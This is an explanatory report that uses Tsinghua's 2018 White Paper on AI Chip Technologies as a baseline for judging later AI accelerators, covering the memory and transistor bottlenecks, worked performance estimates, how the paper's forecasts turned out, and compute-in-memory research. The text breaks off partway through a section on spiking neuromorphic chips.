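# Tsinghua's 2018 White Paper on AI Chip Technologies as a Baseline for Judging Chinese Accelerators

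## What the white paper is and what it covers

The *White Paper on AI Chip Technologies* (人工智能芯片技术白皮书) is a technical survey that Tsinghua University and the Beijing Innovation Center for Future Chips published in December 2018. It covers AI chips, or accelerators, which are chips designed or adapted to run neural networks efficiently. Neural networks are programs that learn from data by adjusting large sets of numbers, and ordinary processors run them slowly and use a lot of energy doing so. The survey describes competing designs for faster hardware, the physical limits they all face, and laboratory research that might overcome those limits.

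The White Paper on AI Chip Technologies is about the technology and discusses China only incidentally, so it lacks much of what a reader would look for in a baseline for judging later Chinese chips.

### Authors and editions

You Zheng and Wei Shaojun chaired the committee that wrote the paper, with Wu Huaqiang and Deng Ning as vice-chairs. Other members came from Stanford, Duke, Notre Dame and the University of California, Santa Barbara; from institutions in Pennsylvania, Hong Kong and Taiwan; and from Synopsys, an American chip design software company. Given that membership, the paper is closer to what an international group of chip researchers agreed on in 2018 than to a statement of Chinese national strategy.

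The Beijing centre dates from 2015. Finadium's *ICFC*, a short notice of the paper's release, lists brain-inspired chips, reconfigurable chips and new kinds of memory among the centre's main research fields. The paper gives all three generous space. The centre was therefore publishing a survey that partly covered technologies it was trying to develop, so its optimism about them deserves some skepticism.

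Synced's *Tsinghua University Paper Identifies AI Chip Trends & Bottlenecks*, a news report of 20 December 2018, offered the paper for download in Chinese and English and quoted the English statement of purpose: "to inform readers about the competing technologies and the development trends of AI chips." Synced counted 56 pages and eight chapters, but the Chinese text has ten chapters. Synced most likely left out the introduction and the closing outlook, since its summary starts with the key attributes of AI chips, the subject of chapter 2. The Chinese text has also been reposted on other sites, so anyone quoting an exact figure should say which copy it came from.

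There is no good reason to attribute the English version to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), although CSET translates many Chinese white papers. The English text was already available in December 2018, and no CSET translation has come to light. The white paper is also missing from CSET's (2023) list of its seven most noteworthy translations of Chinese white papers on the AI industry, though that proves little by itself because the list is a selection. The list does include a 2018 white paper on AI standardisation by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is easy to confuse with this one because the Chinese titles are similar.

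### The vocabulary of AI chips

A neural network is first trained and then used for inference. In training, a program processes large amounts of data and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. In inference, the trained network processes new inputs, such as a photograph that was not in the training data. Training needs far more computation than inference, and it usually needs floating-point arithmetic, in which a movable decimal point allows numbers to be very large or very small. Inference can often use small whole numbers instead.

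Both stages consist mostly of one step repeated a huge number of times. To compute one output of a network layer, the chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. This step is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and engineers count it as two operations. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs needs a million MACs, or two million operations, each time it runs.

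Chip speeds are rated in TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second, or in TOPS, trillions of operations per second of any kind, usually on whole numbers. A chip rated at 1 TFLOPS could finish the layer just described in two millionths of a second if every arithmetic unit stayed busy and every number arrived on time. In practice neither happens reliably, so the ratings are upper limits. TOPS/W is the speed divided by the power the chip draws. One TOPS/W means a trillion operations per joule, or one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation.

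These ratings depend heavily on precision, the number of bits used for each value. A million weights take up four megabytes at 32 bits each and one megabyte at 8 bits, and a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller and uses much less energy than one that multiplies 32-bit numbers. An 8-bit TOPS figure therefore can't be compared with a 32-bit TFLOPS figure, even for the same chip.

Three kinds of chip recur in the literature. AMiner's *人工智能芯片研究报告* (2018), a separate survey from Tsinghua's computer science department, explains how they differ, starting with the ordinary central processor, or CPU. A CPU uses much of its area and time to fetch and interpret instructions, and only a small part of it does arithmetic.

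A GPU (graphics processing unit) devotes most of its transistors to arithmetic units that work in parallel. It suits training very well, but it draws a lot of power, needs a CPU to direct it, and leaves much of its capacity idle when it processes a single input. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) contains many basic logic gates and memory, and the user sets the wiring between them by loading a configuration file. Because the wiring embodies the algorithm, the chip has no instructions to fetch, which saves time and energy. However, it is hard to program, and it has less total computing power because the adjustable wiring takes up much of the chip. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has circuits laid out for one kind of task, and Google's TPU is the best-known example for neural networks. ASICs give the best performance per watt, but they are slow and expensive to develop,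 and the owner cannot rewire them if the algorithms change. AMiner recommended FPGAs while deep learning methods were still changing, and ASICs once they had settled.

Memory matters as much as arithmetic here. SRAM (static random-access memory) sits on the processor chip itself and is very fast, but each bit takes up a lot of silicon, so a chip can hold only a limited amount. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) packs bits much more densely on separate chips, but the data has to travel farther. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is stacked DRAM that manufacturers place beside the processor in the same package, which shortens that distance and lets more data move at once. Generally, memory closer to the arithmetic units is faster, but it costs more per byte and there is less of it.

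A process node is the label for a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 14 nm or 7 nm. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation, though the label no longer corresponds to any one measurement on the chip. Chinese designs of the time used several generations of this technology. According to AMiner, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Huawei's Kirin 970 phone processor at 10 nm and the first processor from the Beijing startup Horizon Robotics at 40 nm.

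### Three classes of chip, two places to put them

The committee sorted AI chips into three classes. Universal chips, such as GPUs, serve many purposes but can run AI programs efficiently once engineers have tuned the hardware and software. Machine learning accelerators are designed mainly to speed up neural networks. The committee called them the most popular form of AI chip, and Synced's example is the TPU. Neuromorphic chips are modeled on biological neurons, which usually communicate in brief pulses. These chips were still at the research stage in 2018.

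The committee classifies chips by what they are for, while the terms GPU, FPGA and ASIC describe how a chip's circuits are built, so the two schemes only partly match. IBM's TrueNorth, for instance, uses custom digital circuits, as an ASIC does, but belongs with the neuromorphic chips because those circuits imitate neurons and synapses.

The paper also divides chips by location. Cloud chips sit in data centres, where the design depends on accuracy, parallel processing and the volume of data. Among them, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPU offered high performance and memory bandwidth. Edge chips sit in devices such as phones, cameras and cars, where the priorities are energy efficiency, response time, cost and privacy. In 2018 training still took place in the cloud, while inference was moving to the edge because some applications, such as driver assistance, cannot wait for a distant server's answer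 before reacting to a pedestrian.

*我国人工智能芯片发展探析* (2025), an article on the development of AI chips in China in the journal 中国工程科学, still uses this division, grouping world trends under cloud chips, edge chips and neuromorphic chips. A chip from 2025 can therefore be compared with its 2018 predecessor in the same category. The division also helps avoid the common mistake of comparing a data-centre chip's speed with a phone chip's and treating the difference as progress.

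### The ten chapters

1. The introduction argues for the strategic importance of an AI chip industry and outlines the rest of the paper.
2. The chapter on key attributes gives the technical background and sets out what a good AI chip needs, including support for training or inference, suitable numerical precision, adaptable hardware and usable software tools.
3. A review of the state of the field takes cloud and edge chips in turn and then looks at how the two can share work.
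4. The chapter on technical challenges deals with two bottlenecks, the cost of moving data between memory and processor and the slowing improvement of silicon transistors.
5. The chapter on architecture predicts larger storage, petaflop speeds and scalability in the cloud, extreme efficiency at the edge, and a growing role for "software-defined chips", whose hardware reconfigures itself while running to suit the algorithm.
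6. The memory chapter covers DRAM and flash storage outside the processor, SRAM on it, and newer memories that keep their contents without power.
7. The chapter on emerging computing technologies describes ways to bring arithmetic closer to memory or to carry it out inside the memory array.
8. The neuromorphic chapter explains the algorithms and features of brain-inspired chips, along with their prospects and difficulties.
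9. The chapter on benchmarking asks how to measure AI chips fairly and what a roadmap for the field would need.
10. The outlook considers where the technology might go next.

Chapters 3 to 5 are the most useful for comparing with later commercial products because they cover chips that companies were already selling or about to sell. Chapters 6 to 8 focus more on research, and their forecasts were the most likely to be wrong.

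### What the paper leaves out

The committee did not analyse export controls or consider whether Chinese companies could count on access to foundries (factories that make chips designed by other firms), lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon) or foreign chip-design software. It did not rank China against other countries or give a performance figure for any Chinese commercial chip.

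These subjects were publicly discussed at the time. DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core*, published on 7 December 2018, recounted that Xi Jinping was calling for "self-reliance" in core technologies that April, and that a United States ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had made the issue more pressing. New America's copy of the article also reported that every leading Chinese AI chip firm had signed up with TSMC for production, a dependence the white paper does not describe.

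The gap appears to reflect the white paper's scope more than evasion. CSET's *AI Chips*, an American primer from 2020, also leaves out the details of the supply chain and the best targets for export controls, though CSET covered those in separate publications. The white paper uses "bottleneck" to mean the physical and architectural limits described in chapter 4, which Nvidia and Google faced as much as any company in Beijing. Readers today could mistake the word for a reference to foreign sanctions or missing machinery, which is what it suggests in current discussions of Chinese chips.

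### The other Tsinghua report

Readers who remember a late-2018 Tsinghua report that did discuss China's position are probably thinking of the AMiner survey of AI chips. It was the fourteenth report in a series from AMiner, a database of researchers, and Tsinghua's computer science department issued it jointly with a national engineering knowledge centre. It came out a few weeks before the white paper. Its cover is dated October 2018, and an inside page is dated November.

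Its section on China describes an industry at an early stage, in which most design firms relied on foreign IP cores, the ready-made circuit designs that companies license and build into their own chips. AMiner nonetheless thought AI gave China an excellent chance to overtake, because no one had yet monopolised the software and customers around the new chips and Chinese firms were starting level with their foreign rivals. It saw fragmentation as the domestic industry's weakness, with many startups each going its own way and none with the market scale of the big foreign companies.

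The claim about the starting line is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. AMiner calls Nvidia the undisputed leader of the AI chip market and describes Google's TensorFlow, which many developers then used to build their networks, as absolutely dominant in deep learning. Nvidia and Google therefore had a considerable head start in the kind of ecosystem that AMiner expected to decide the competition.

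The AMiner report includes information that the white paper lacks. It maps where AI chip researchers worked, with the United States first, Britain second and China in the group behind them. It also profiles Chinese companies and gives some figures for their products. One is 1.92 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision for the neural network unit in Huawei's Kirin 970, a unit based on a design from the Chinese startup Cambricon. For DeePhi, a Beijing startup that the American company Xilinx bought in July 2018, the report gives energy efficiency as 24,000 times that of an Intel Xeon processor and 3,000 times that of an Nvidia Titan X. Neither figure should go into a baseline as it stands, because the report does not describe the tests and DeePhi's design works on networks that engineers have already compressed.

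## The two bottlenecks and the chip figures of 2018

Most of the white paper's technical argument rests on the two bottlenecks in its fourth chapter, data movement and the slowing improvement of transistors.

### The von Neumann bottleneck

Nearly every computer follows a design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor does the arithmetic and a separate memory holds the program and the data. Each number has to move from memory to the processor, and many results have to move back. If the connection is too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Engineers call this limit the von Neumann bottleneck, or the memory wall. Neural networks run into it constantly because they have so many weights to fetch.

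Fetching a number from memory also takes far more energy than computing with it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the energy for reading 64 bits from off-chip DRAM as 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation on the chip. These are rough values for an old 45 nm process, but the gap has not narrowed as fast as transistors have improved.

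The committee saw two ways to ease the memory bottleneck. One is to access memory less often. A designer can use a network with fewer weights, store each weight in fewer bits, compress the data, or recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. The other is to reduce the time and energy each access takes by shortening the distance data travels, with HBM beside the processor or more SRAM on it. Compute-in-memory shortens the distance most, since it does the arithmetic inside the memory array.

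### One image on a V100

The paper has figures for VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014, and for the V100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU in 2018. These are enough to estimate how long the chip takes to do the arithmetic and to read the weights. The V100 can perform 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 900 GB per second from its memory.

VGG16 begins with convolution layers, which slide small sets of weights across the image and use each weight about a thousand times. It ends with fully connected layers, which use each weight once. The convolution layers need 15.3 billion MACs, or 30.6 billion operations, which the V100 performs in 0.26 milliseconds at full speed. The fully connected layers have 124 million weights, which take up 248 MB at two bytes each. The V100 reads them in 0.28 milliseconds.

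| VGG16 layers | Weights | MACs per image | Arithmetic | Reading weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 14.7 million | 15.3 billion | 0.26 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Fully connected | 124 million | 124 million | 0.002 ms | 0.28 ms |

The fully connected layers account for less than 1% of the arithmetic but about half the time. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would make the convolutions run almost twice as fast without noticeably speeding up the rest. Real times would be longer than estimated, because the estimate ignores intermediate results and assumes that the chip reads data and calculates simultaneously, both at peak speed.

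Patel and Singh use a general form of this calculation, the roofline model. A chip's speed cannot exceed either its peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the program performs per byte it reads. The V100 has a peak rate of 120 TFLOPS and a bandwidth of 900 GB/s, so it needs about 133 operations per byte to reach that peak. VGG16's convolution layers perform about 1,040 operations per byte, and its fully connected layers perform one.

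If the chip processes images in batches, it can read each weight once and apply it to the whole batch. Every extra image then adds 0.002 milliseconds of arithmetic to the fully connected layers and no extra weight reading. At about 133 images, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and the arithmetic units are fully occupied. But the convolutions for 133 images take about 34 milliseconds, so someone who could have had an answer in half a millisecond has to wait for the whole batch. Batching is therefore of little use for a camera in a car, which delivers one frame at a time.

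Generating text with a large language model resembles running fully connected layers on a single image. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide the work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so each weight is used for many tokens (words or pieces of words) and arithmetic usually limits speed. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights again for every token. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

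A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits. Nvidia's B200, with 8 TB/s of bandwidth and about 2,250 TFLOPS, would need at least 17.5 milliseconds to read those weights for one token and about 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Companies that serve such models therefore batch requests so that many users share each read of the weights. But batching helps less than it does with VGG16, because each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which the chip rereads at every step. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-weight Llama model from Meta needs a 42.9 GB cache. The memory bottleneck the committee described therefore limits language models more than it limited the image networks of its time.

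### The CMOS bottleneck

CMOS is the standard technology for building circuits from silicon transistors. For decades, manufacturers made chips faster and reduced the energy used per operation by making transistors smaller. By 2018 these gains were shrinking. Very small transistors never switch off completely, so they leak current even when idle. Lowering the voltage used to be a main way to save energy, but transistors that work at very low voltages leak more, which limits how far designers can lower it.

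Shrinking transistors also became more expensive. CSET described transistors in leading chips as only a few atoms wide and said the industry's spending on equipment and skilled staff was growing at an unsustainable rate. Specialised design was the obvious way to make up for this. CSET estimated that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU offers a gain equal to 26 years of ordinary CPU improvement.

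This bottleneck makes the memory problem harder to solve. Storing all the weights in SRAM on the processor would eliminate most of the slow trips to outside memory, but SRAM is bulky and leaks current. Even the much newer WSE-3, a giant chip from the American company Cerebras that keeps its working data in SRAM, has only 44 GB on 46,225 square millimetres, or about 95 MB per square centimetre. At that density, an ordinary chip of the largest practical size, a little over eight square centimetres, would hold less than 800 MB. VGG16 would fit on one such chip, but the 140 GB language model would need about 180.

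### The reference figures

The white paper's figures for cloud hardware describe American products, and all the speeds are peak ratings.

| System | Chips | Peak speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 1 | 120 TFLOPS | 16 GB HBM2 | 900 GB/s |
| Google Cloud TPU | 4 | 180 TFLOPS | 64 GB | 2,400 GB/s |
| Google TPU pod | 256 | 11.5 PFLOPS | 4 TB | – |
| Nvidia DGX-2 | 16 | 2 PFLOPS | – | – |

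A PFLOPS, or petaFLOPS, is a thousand TFLOPS. The paper describes the pod as "64 TPU2", which must mean 64 boards with four chips each. Sixty-four boards at 180 TFLOPS and 64 GB each provide 11,520 TFLOPS and 4,096 GB, which match both totals. Sixty-four single chips would provide only 2.9 PFLOPS and 1 TB. Reading "64 TPU2" as 64 chips would therefore overstate the speed of each of Google's 2018 chips by a factor of four.

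The number format matters just as much. *Deep Learning Processor List*, an online catalogue of AI chips, gives the DGX-2's 2 petaflops at half precision (16 bits). The DGX-2 contains 16 V100s, and 16 times 120 TFLOPS is 1.92 petaflops, so the V100's rating must also be for 16-bit arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 reaches about 15 TFLOPS, an eighth as much.

The White Paper's figure of 16 GB for the V100 is on the low side for 2018. Ma and Patterson list four stacks of HBM2 on the V100 and a maximum of 8 GB per stack, so the chip could hold 32 GB, and Nvidia was already selling a 32 GB version when the White Paper came out. A later chip's growth in memory will look twice as large against the 16 GB figure as against the 32 GB version.

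The Google board has 1.5 times the V100's arithmetic speed but 2.7 times its bandwidth, so comparing TFLOPS alone would miss most of the board's advantage in reading weights. If its four chips split VGG16's fully connected weights equally, they could read them in about 0.10 milliseconds, compared with 0.28 for the V100.

### Efficiency at the edge

The committee treated TOPS/W as a key measure for edge devices and discussed three ways to raise it: low precision, sparsity and processing data near the sensor. Sparsity means that many of a network's values are zero, so a chip that detects the zeros can skip those multiplications and avoid storing or moving the values. Processing data near the sensor means, for instance, running the first steps of image recognition beside the camera chip and sending on only the results.

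The paper's most striking number is a record of 772 TOPS/W, for one-bit arithmetic. A one-bit value has only two states, so a single logic gate can do the multiplication, and the addition amounts to counting. A 16-bit multiplier has to combine each bit of one number with each bit of the other, which makes 256 pairs, and then add the results. If energy grew in proportion to the number of pairs, 772 TOPS/W at one bit would correspond to about 3 TOPS/W at 16 bits. That conversion is crude, but it shows how much of the record comes from the number format. Networks also tend to lose accuracy at one bit, so each operation does less useful work.

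### Thinker and the software-defined chip

The committee's example of a software-defined chip was Thinker, a research processor from Tsinghua's own microelectronics institute. Unlike an FPGA, with its adjustable wiring between basic logic gates, Thinker has fixed arithmetic units that switch between a limited set of arrangements while the chip is running. It can reconfigure itself in three ways:

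- **The computing array.** Each unit can change its function to suit the operation a layer needs, and the chip can divide the array between different kinds of network running at the same time.
- **Memory bandwidth.** The chip changes how data is laid out in its on-chip memory and how much of it the arithmetic units receive at once, so that they can reuse more of it.
- **Bit width.** The units work at 16 bits when accuracy matters and at 8 bits when speed matters more.

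This flexibility is useful for networks such as VGG16, whose convolution layers need arithmetic and whose fully connected layers need bandwidth. A fixed design that suits one type of layer will leave hardware idle during the other. The Thinker team's paper *低功耗神经网络计算芯片技术研究* (Yan, Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2019) combines the reconfigurable hardware with ways of organising memory access to save power.

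TSMC made Thinker on a 65 nm process, which was already old. Its peak speed is 409.6 GOPS (billions of operations per second), or about 0.4 TOPS. The white paper gives its efficiency as 1.6 to 5.09 TOPS/W, but the title of the Thinker paper it cites gives 1.06 to 5.09, so the 1.6 is evidently a typo for 1.06.

Thinker's best efficiency figure is not directly comparable with the rating of a data-centre chip. Nvidia's B200, which is several generations newer, delivers about 2,250 TFLOPS at 16 bits within a limit of 1,000 watts, or 2.25 TFLOPS/W, less than half Thinker's best figure. However, Thinker's figure probably comes from its 8-bit mode under favourable conditions, while the B200's power limit covers a complete package with 192 GB of memory. The B200 is also about 5,500 times as fast. Thinker is good evidence that Tsinghua could design an inventive low-power processor, but it offers little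 evidence about whether China could build a competitive data-centre chip.

The committee also had close ties to the technology it was recommending. Wei Shaojun, its co-chair, co-wrote the 2019 Thinker paper, as did Yin Shouyi, whom TMTPost identifies as a co-founder of the chip company Qingwei Intelligence. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* reports that Wei was still making the argument in a November 2025 speech, in which he maintained that software-defined chips with closely attached memory, made with Chinese 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM, could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm chips.

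The forecast that software-defined chips would gain ground has only partly come true. The American company SambaNova sells a reconfigurable processor, the SN40L, that reportedly serves a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 chips. But Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs still bring in about 80% of AI accelerator revenue, which leaves only a small part of the market for reconfigurable designs.

### How the cloud forecasts turned out

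According to Synced's summary, the committee expected cloud chips to push processing power to petaFLOPS. The TPU pod and the DGX-2 had already passed that mark as systems, so the prediction is only meaningful for single chips, and for those it was right. At 16 bits, Nvidia's H100 came within about 1% of a petaFLOPS in 2022. AMD's MI300X was then rated at 1,307 TFLOPS, although an independent test measured only about 620. The B200 easily exceeds a petaFLOPS, even counting its two dies separately. Nvidia rates its current Rubin GPU at 4 PFLOPS at 16 bits, which is the figure to compare with 2018. It also advertises 50 PFLOPS, but that figure uses 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip zeros.

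Memory capacity and bandwidth grew as the committee expected, though more slowly than arithmetic speed. Compared with the paper's V100, Rubin has 33 times the 16-bit speed, 18 times the memory and 21 times the bandwidth. Rubin needs about 208 operations per byte to stay busy, while the V100 needed 133. Ma and Patterson found a wider gap from 2012 to 2022, when the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold. HBM's price per gigabyte also rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. Early specifications can overstate performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave Rubin's bandwidth as 22 TB/s in January 2026, but Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s.

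The prediction of wafer-scale chips, which use a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting it into separate chips, also came true. It was not a daring prediction, because the trade press had already reported Cerebras's plans to build one. *细读EETimes的AI芯片文章* (唐, 2018), a commentary from January 2018, quotes EE Times on those plans and on a processor without DRAM from the British startup Graphcore. Cerebras built its chip, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity from the company in a deal worth more than $10 billion. Graphcore struggled commercially and was acquired in 2024.

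However, language models soon outgrew the SRAM on chips from Cerebras and Groq, another American company, and Ma and Patterson note that both firms later had to add external DRAM. Groq's first chip has about 230 MB of SRAM, so serving a 70-billion-weight model takes around 576 chips, but each user gets text about ten times as fast as from an H100.

Dedicated inference chips took longer to become standard than the committee's forecast might suggest. Google's first TPU, which predates the White Paper, could only do inference, and Amazon developed its Inferentia line for inference. But in January 2026, Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, wrote that no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for language-model inference. That April, Google announced separate designs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering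 two chips for two crucial tasks*.

The differences between Google's training and inference chips follow from the memory bottleneck. The inference chip has 20% less arithmetic speed than the training chip, but a third more memory and bandwidth and three times the SRAM, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Google's engineers chose the amount of SRAM to fit the key-value caches of reasoning models, according to the company's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a planned TPU 8i Max with double the SRAM and bandwidth. Nvidia instead licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and now offers racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin.

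The committee expected both FPGAs and ASICs to keep their advantages in the cloud, and it was half right. ASICs from Google and Amazon now train and serve leading models, while FPGAs remain niche. One FPGA design, FlightLLM, ran a 7-billion-weight Llama model with six times the energy efficiency of a V100S, a variant of the V100 GPU. But that was at a batch size of one, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused.

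Selling whole systems, as Nvidia already did with the DGX-2 in 2018, has become central to the business. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs rated at 288 PFLOPS at 16 bits, 144 times the DGX-2. Google's systems have grown even more. ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference in 2026 that a full TPU 8t system has 9,600 chips, 2 PB of shared memory and a speed of 121 exaFLOPS (121,000 PFLOPS), about 10,500 times that of the 2018 pod. The new figure must be for 4-bit arithmetic, since heise online's 4-bit rating of 12.6 PFLOPS per chip gives the same total for 9,600 chips. Memory capacity, which does not depend on the number format, grew about 500-fold, with nearly 40 times as many chips.

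## Checking the forecasts for memory and brain-inspired chips

The white paper forecasts three stages for memory technology. Better memory would first help ordinary digital accelerators. In the medium term, chips would do arithmetic inside the memory array, and in the long term, neuromorphic chips would use memristors as synapses. A memristor is a memory cell that stores a value as an adjustable electrical resistance and keeps it without power. The best-known kind is ReRAM (resistive random-access memory).

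The first stage has arrived, but mostly through faster HBM. New kinds of memory cell have made much less difference, in good part because of their basic properties.

### What each kind of memory is good for

Besides speed, designers consider cell size and endurance, the number of writes a cell survives. Engineers measure cell size in F², where F is the width of the smallest feature a process can print. These figures are typical orders of magnitude, and good laboratory devices can beat them.

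| Memory | Read delay | Write delay | Endurance (writes) | Cell size | Keeps data without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 1 ns | 1 ns | over 10¹⁶ | over 100 F² | No |
| DRAM | 10 ns | 10 ns | over 10¹⁶ | 6 F² | No |
| NAND flash | 10 µs | 100 µs or more | 10⁴ | under 4 F² | Yes |
| Magnetic (MRAM) | under 10 ns | under 10 ns | 10¹⁴ | 6–50 F² | Yes |
| Phase-change | under 10 ns | 50 ns | 10⁹–10¹² | 4–30 F² | Yes |
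| ReRAM | under 10 ns | under 10 ns | 10⁶–10¹² | 4–12 F² | Yes |

*In-memory computing to break the memory wall*, a review by Huang, Liu and colleagues from Fudan University, explains how the three newer types of memory work. MRAM has two thin magnetic layers, and its resistance depends on whether they are magnetized in the same direction. Phase-change memory heats a material to switch it between an orderly, conductive state and a disordered, resistive one. In ReRAM, a voltage gathers defects in an insulating layer into a thin conductive filament, and the opposite voltage breaks the filament.

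ReRAM's small cells and quick reads suit inference, where the chip writes the weights once and then reads them constantly. Training wears the cells out faster because it keeps rewriting the weights. A cell that survives a million writes would last less than 12 days if training updated it once a second. A cell that survives a trillion writes would also last less than 12 days if it were used as working memory and the processor rewrote it a million times a second. SRAM and DRAM practically never wear out, so they are still used for both training and working memory. Intel tried to sell a new non-volatile memory, Optane, to fill the gap between DRAM and flash, but gave up in 2022.

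### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

The medium-term forecast depends on using these cells for arithmetic as well as storage. The usual design is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. It runs a layer of a neural network in five steps:

1. A programming circuit sets each cell's conductance, G, to represent one weight. Conductance is the inverse of resistance.
2. Converters turn the input numbers into voltages, V, and apply one to each row.
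3. Each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage on its row. This is Ohm's law, and it does the multiplication.
4. The currents from all the cells in a column run into the same wire and add up, which does the accumulation.
5. A converter at the end of each column turns the total current back into a digital number.

The current in column j is therefore I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i, where the sum runs over the rows i.

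In an example grid with two rows and two columns, the cells in the first row have conductances of 50 and 10 microsiemens, and those in the second have 20 and 40. The inputs are 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 volts on the second.

- Column 1: 50 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 12 microamperes
- Column 2: 10 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 6 microamperes

The grid does all four multiplications at once without moving the weights. Many weights are negative, and they can't be stored directly because a conductance can't be negative. *Memristive and CMOS Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* describes a common solution, storing each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. A weight of −30 could be stored as a cell at 10 minus a cell at 40.

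But the cells are imprecise. A ReRAM filament forms a little differently each time, so a cell that should have a conductance of 50 may end up at 52.5, and the neighbouring cell may respond differently to the same pulse. If the cells set to 50 and 20 both come out 5% too high, column 1 gives 12.6 microamperes instead of 12.

Larger arrays add up more of these errors, and small errors shared by a whole column can distort the result more than larger random ones. Suppose a column of 1,000 positive cells carries 500 microamperes and the matching negative column carries 480, so the answer is the difference, 20 microamperes. If every cell is off by a random 5% or so, most of the errors cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by about 1.1 microamperes, or 5.5%. But if the whole positive column drifts down by 2%, it loses 10 microamperes, which is half the answer.

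The other large overhead is conversion between digital and analogue signals. Huang and colleagues show a chip with a 54 × 108 crossbar that has three digital-to-analogue converters and one analogue-to-digital converter for every row and column, or 486 and 162 in total, for only 5,832 cells. Higher precision adds to the converter overhead. A column of 1,000 one-bit cells with one-bit inputs can produce 1,001 different totals, and telling them apart takes about 10 bits. Designers can share converters between columns, but those columns must then be read in turn.

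### Yao's faces and what came after

The white paper's main experimental evidence came from the laboratory of Wu Huaqiang, one of the committee's vice-chairs. Yao (2017), in *Face classification using electronic synapses*, trained a one-layer network on an array of 1,024 ReRAM cells. Its 960 weights connected the 320 pixels of a grey-scale face image to three outputs, one for each person. The network learned from at most nine images, and its accuracy on new images was close to that of an ordinary processor.

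The cells used 1,000 times less energy than an Intel Xeon Phi processor with off-chip memory, but only 20 times less than a hypothetical digital chip with its own ReRAM. So a factor of 50 came from keeping the weights on the chip, which digital designs can also do.

Both ratios leave out the energy used outside the cells, including any needed to convert signals, time the pulses and calculate the weight updates. The off-chip baseline is also odd for such a small network, because 960 weights at 32 bits each take up less than 4 KB and would fit easily in the Xeon Phi's on-chip cache. The experiment showed that a memristor array could learn, but the factor of 1,000 is weak evidence of how a complete chip would compare.

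Wu and Qian He lead the laboratory, which Tsinghua University credits with work on everything from materials to complete systems, in collaboration with a commercial foundry. By 2020 the group had run a five-layer network for recognising handwritten digits on eight arrays of 2,048 cells each, 16 times as many cells as in the face experiment. At two cells per weight, VGG16 would need about 17,000 times as many cells as the 2020 system. In 2023 the group published a paper in *Science* on a chip that could adjust its own weights, which they tested on motion control, image classification and speech recognition.

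A Peking University group addressed the precision problem in *Nature Electronics* in October 2025. The group inverted 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision by correcting a rough analogue answer over several passes, using foundry-made ReRAM cells that stored only three bits each. The method was intended for signal processing in wireless networks, and inverting a small matrix is very different from running a language model.

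Another group has tried flash memory, which already packs in enormous numbers of cells. In *一种基于 3D NAND 存储器的存算一体架构及其系统技术协同优化仿真* (2025), 郑, 刘 and colleagues proposed a small manufacturing change that would let 3D flash do arithmetic. The team came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the flash maker YMTC, so it knew what a factory could produce. Using a simulation, it estimated 20 tokens per second and 5.93 TOPS/W for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. A 70-billion-weight model is more than 500 times as large. 郑 and colleagues also acknowledge that most research on computing in 3D flash has stayed academic.

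The Chinese company WITINMEM sells a flash-based chip that recognises speech in small battery-powered devices. This fits the view of Huang and colleagues that flash and SRAM were closer to commercial use than memristors, because factories already knew how to make them. Memristors have been slow to reach commercial use outside China as well. Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, describes a system built with the University of Southern California that had promising efficiency but did not demonstrate its full potential. The medium-term forecast has so far come true for a few small devices but not for large accelerators.

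### Spiking chips

The white paper's third stage would use memristors to imitate the brain more closely. Most neuromorphic chips use spiking neurons, named after the pulses they send. The standard simple model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total, u, and updates it at each time step:

u(t) = λu(t − 1) + Σ_i w_i s_i(t)

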